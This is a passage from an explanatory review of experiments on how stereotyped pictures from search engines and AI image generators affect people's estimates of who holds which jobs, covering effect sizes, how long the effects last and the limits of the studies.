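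Half of the sets were labeled as AI-generated and the rest as made by an artist. The label made no significant difference. But AlDahoul and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. More importantly, an artist can invent a person too, so the comparison tests whether viewers care who made the picture but not whether they care that the person in it exists.

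None of these experiments showed people the same pictures labelled as either photographs found online or generated images. That would be the most direct test of whether findings about search results apply to generators. Researchers could show everyone the same realistic portraits, tell half that the portraits came from Google Images and half that a model generated them, and then ask everyone to estimate the share of women in the job shown. They would need about 390 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (0.2 standard deviations).

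An AI label might make pictures more influential. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad overall, then saw a second answer. When an AI system disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew the second answer came from an AI system, and 17% of the time if they thought it came from a person. This result may not apply to generated pictures, because people may expect a machine to be good at judging faces, and a picture of an engineer isn't a judgement in the same sense.

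### Small and short-lived effects

The table shows the measured effects. The outcomes differ too much for a direct comparison between rows.

| Study | People | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Not reported | Search pages with 10% or 90% women | Estimated share of women in the job | 5.6 points |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio, main experiment | 130 | Search pages with 10% or 50% women | Choosing the female applicant | About 25 points |
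| Guilbeault and colleagues | 423 | Google pictures or news text | Strength of gender association, from 0 to 1 | 0.06 |
| Glickman and Sharot | 100 | Generated pictures or fractals | Change in choices of white men | About 7 points |

For familiar jobs, the effect of seeing one page is clearly small. The usual reply is that people see such pictures again and again. Suppose that each page moves a person's estimate 7% of the way towards the share it shows, and that people forget nothing between pages. After n pages, the total shift would be:

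shift = gap × (1 − 0.93ⁿ)

If someone correctly believes that women make up half the workers in an occupation and then sees result pages with 43.5% women, one page would lower their estimate by half a point and ten would lower it by 3.4 points. No number of pages could lower it by more than 6.5 points, the gap between their original estimate and the share of women on the pages.

Some image generators have had much larger skews. In spring 2024, women made up only 3% of the people DALL·E 3 showed in jobs that men and women hold in roughly equal numbers. If people responded to such pictures as they do to search results, seeing one set would lower their estimate of the share of women in a job by about three percentage points, and seeing ten sets would lower it by about 24.

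But these totals assume that people forget nothing, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about that. The researchers measured every effect in the same session as the pictures, except in the implicit test three days later. If the effect of each page fades before people see the next one, the shift from typical search pages never grows beyond a point or so. People also meet real accountants and nurses, which may pull their estimates back. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long their effect lasts. A study that showed people skewed pictures every week for several months and then tested them after a break would provide more evidence about lasting effects than another single-session study.

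### Artificial tasks

None of these experiments involved real hiring. Choosing a peruker from two pictures leaves out qualifications, interviews and the consequences of a bad decision, all of which would probably make a picture seen a minute earlier matter much less. Glickman and Sharot showed each image for 1.5 seconds because people look at an image on a phone for about 1.7 seconds on average. But their participants saw a series of pictures of financial managers, which no ordinary feed would show them. None of the experiments tested the effect of seeing a single generated person on a slide.

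The experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues partly addresses this objection, because participants used the real Google and found their own pictures. The effect still appeared, but it was a small change on a slider. There is therefore fairly good evidence that pictures can change what people say about a job immediately afterwards, but much weaker evidence that they change careers or hiring.

### Users who can rewrite the prompt

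A generator is easier to correct than a page of search results, because a user who doesn't want another white male lawyer can ask for someone else. This reduces the harm to users who notice the skew and care about it, but it doesn't help people who see the picture only in a finished slide. A child may also not realise that the first picture is a default she can change.

Users may not notice how much skewed pictures affect them. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from several algorithms. Participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the measured influence was about equal. This evidence is indirect, because estimating dots is very different from choosing a picture of a lawyer.

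Users who notice a skew may still keep it, because many prefer proportions close to those they expect. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments from 2024 and 2025 with 2,994 US adults. Making participants aware of stereotypes did not by itself stop them from choosing stereotyped pictures that seemed harmless. They made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped, so changing a generator's defaults may reduce biased choices more than warnings alone.
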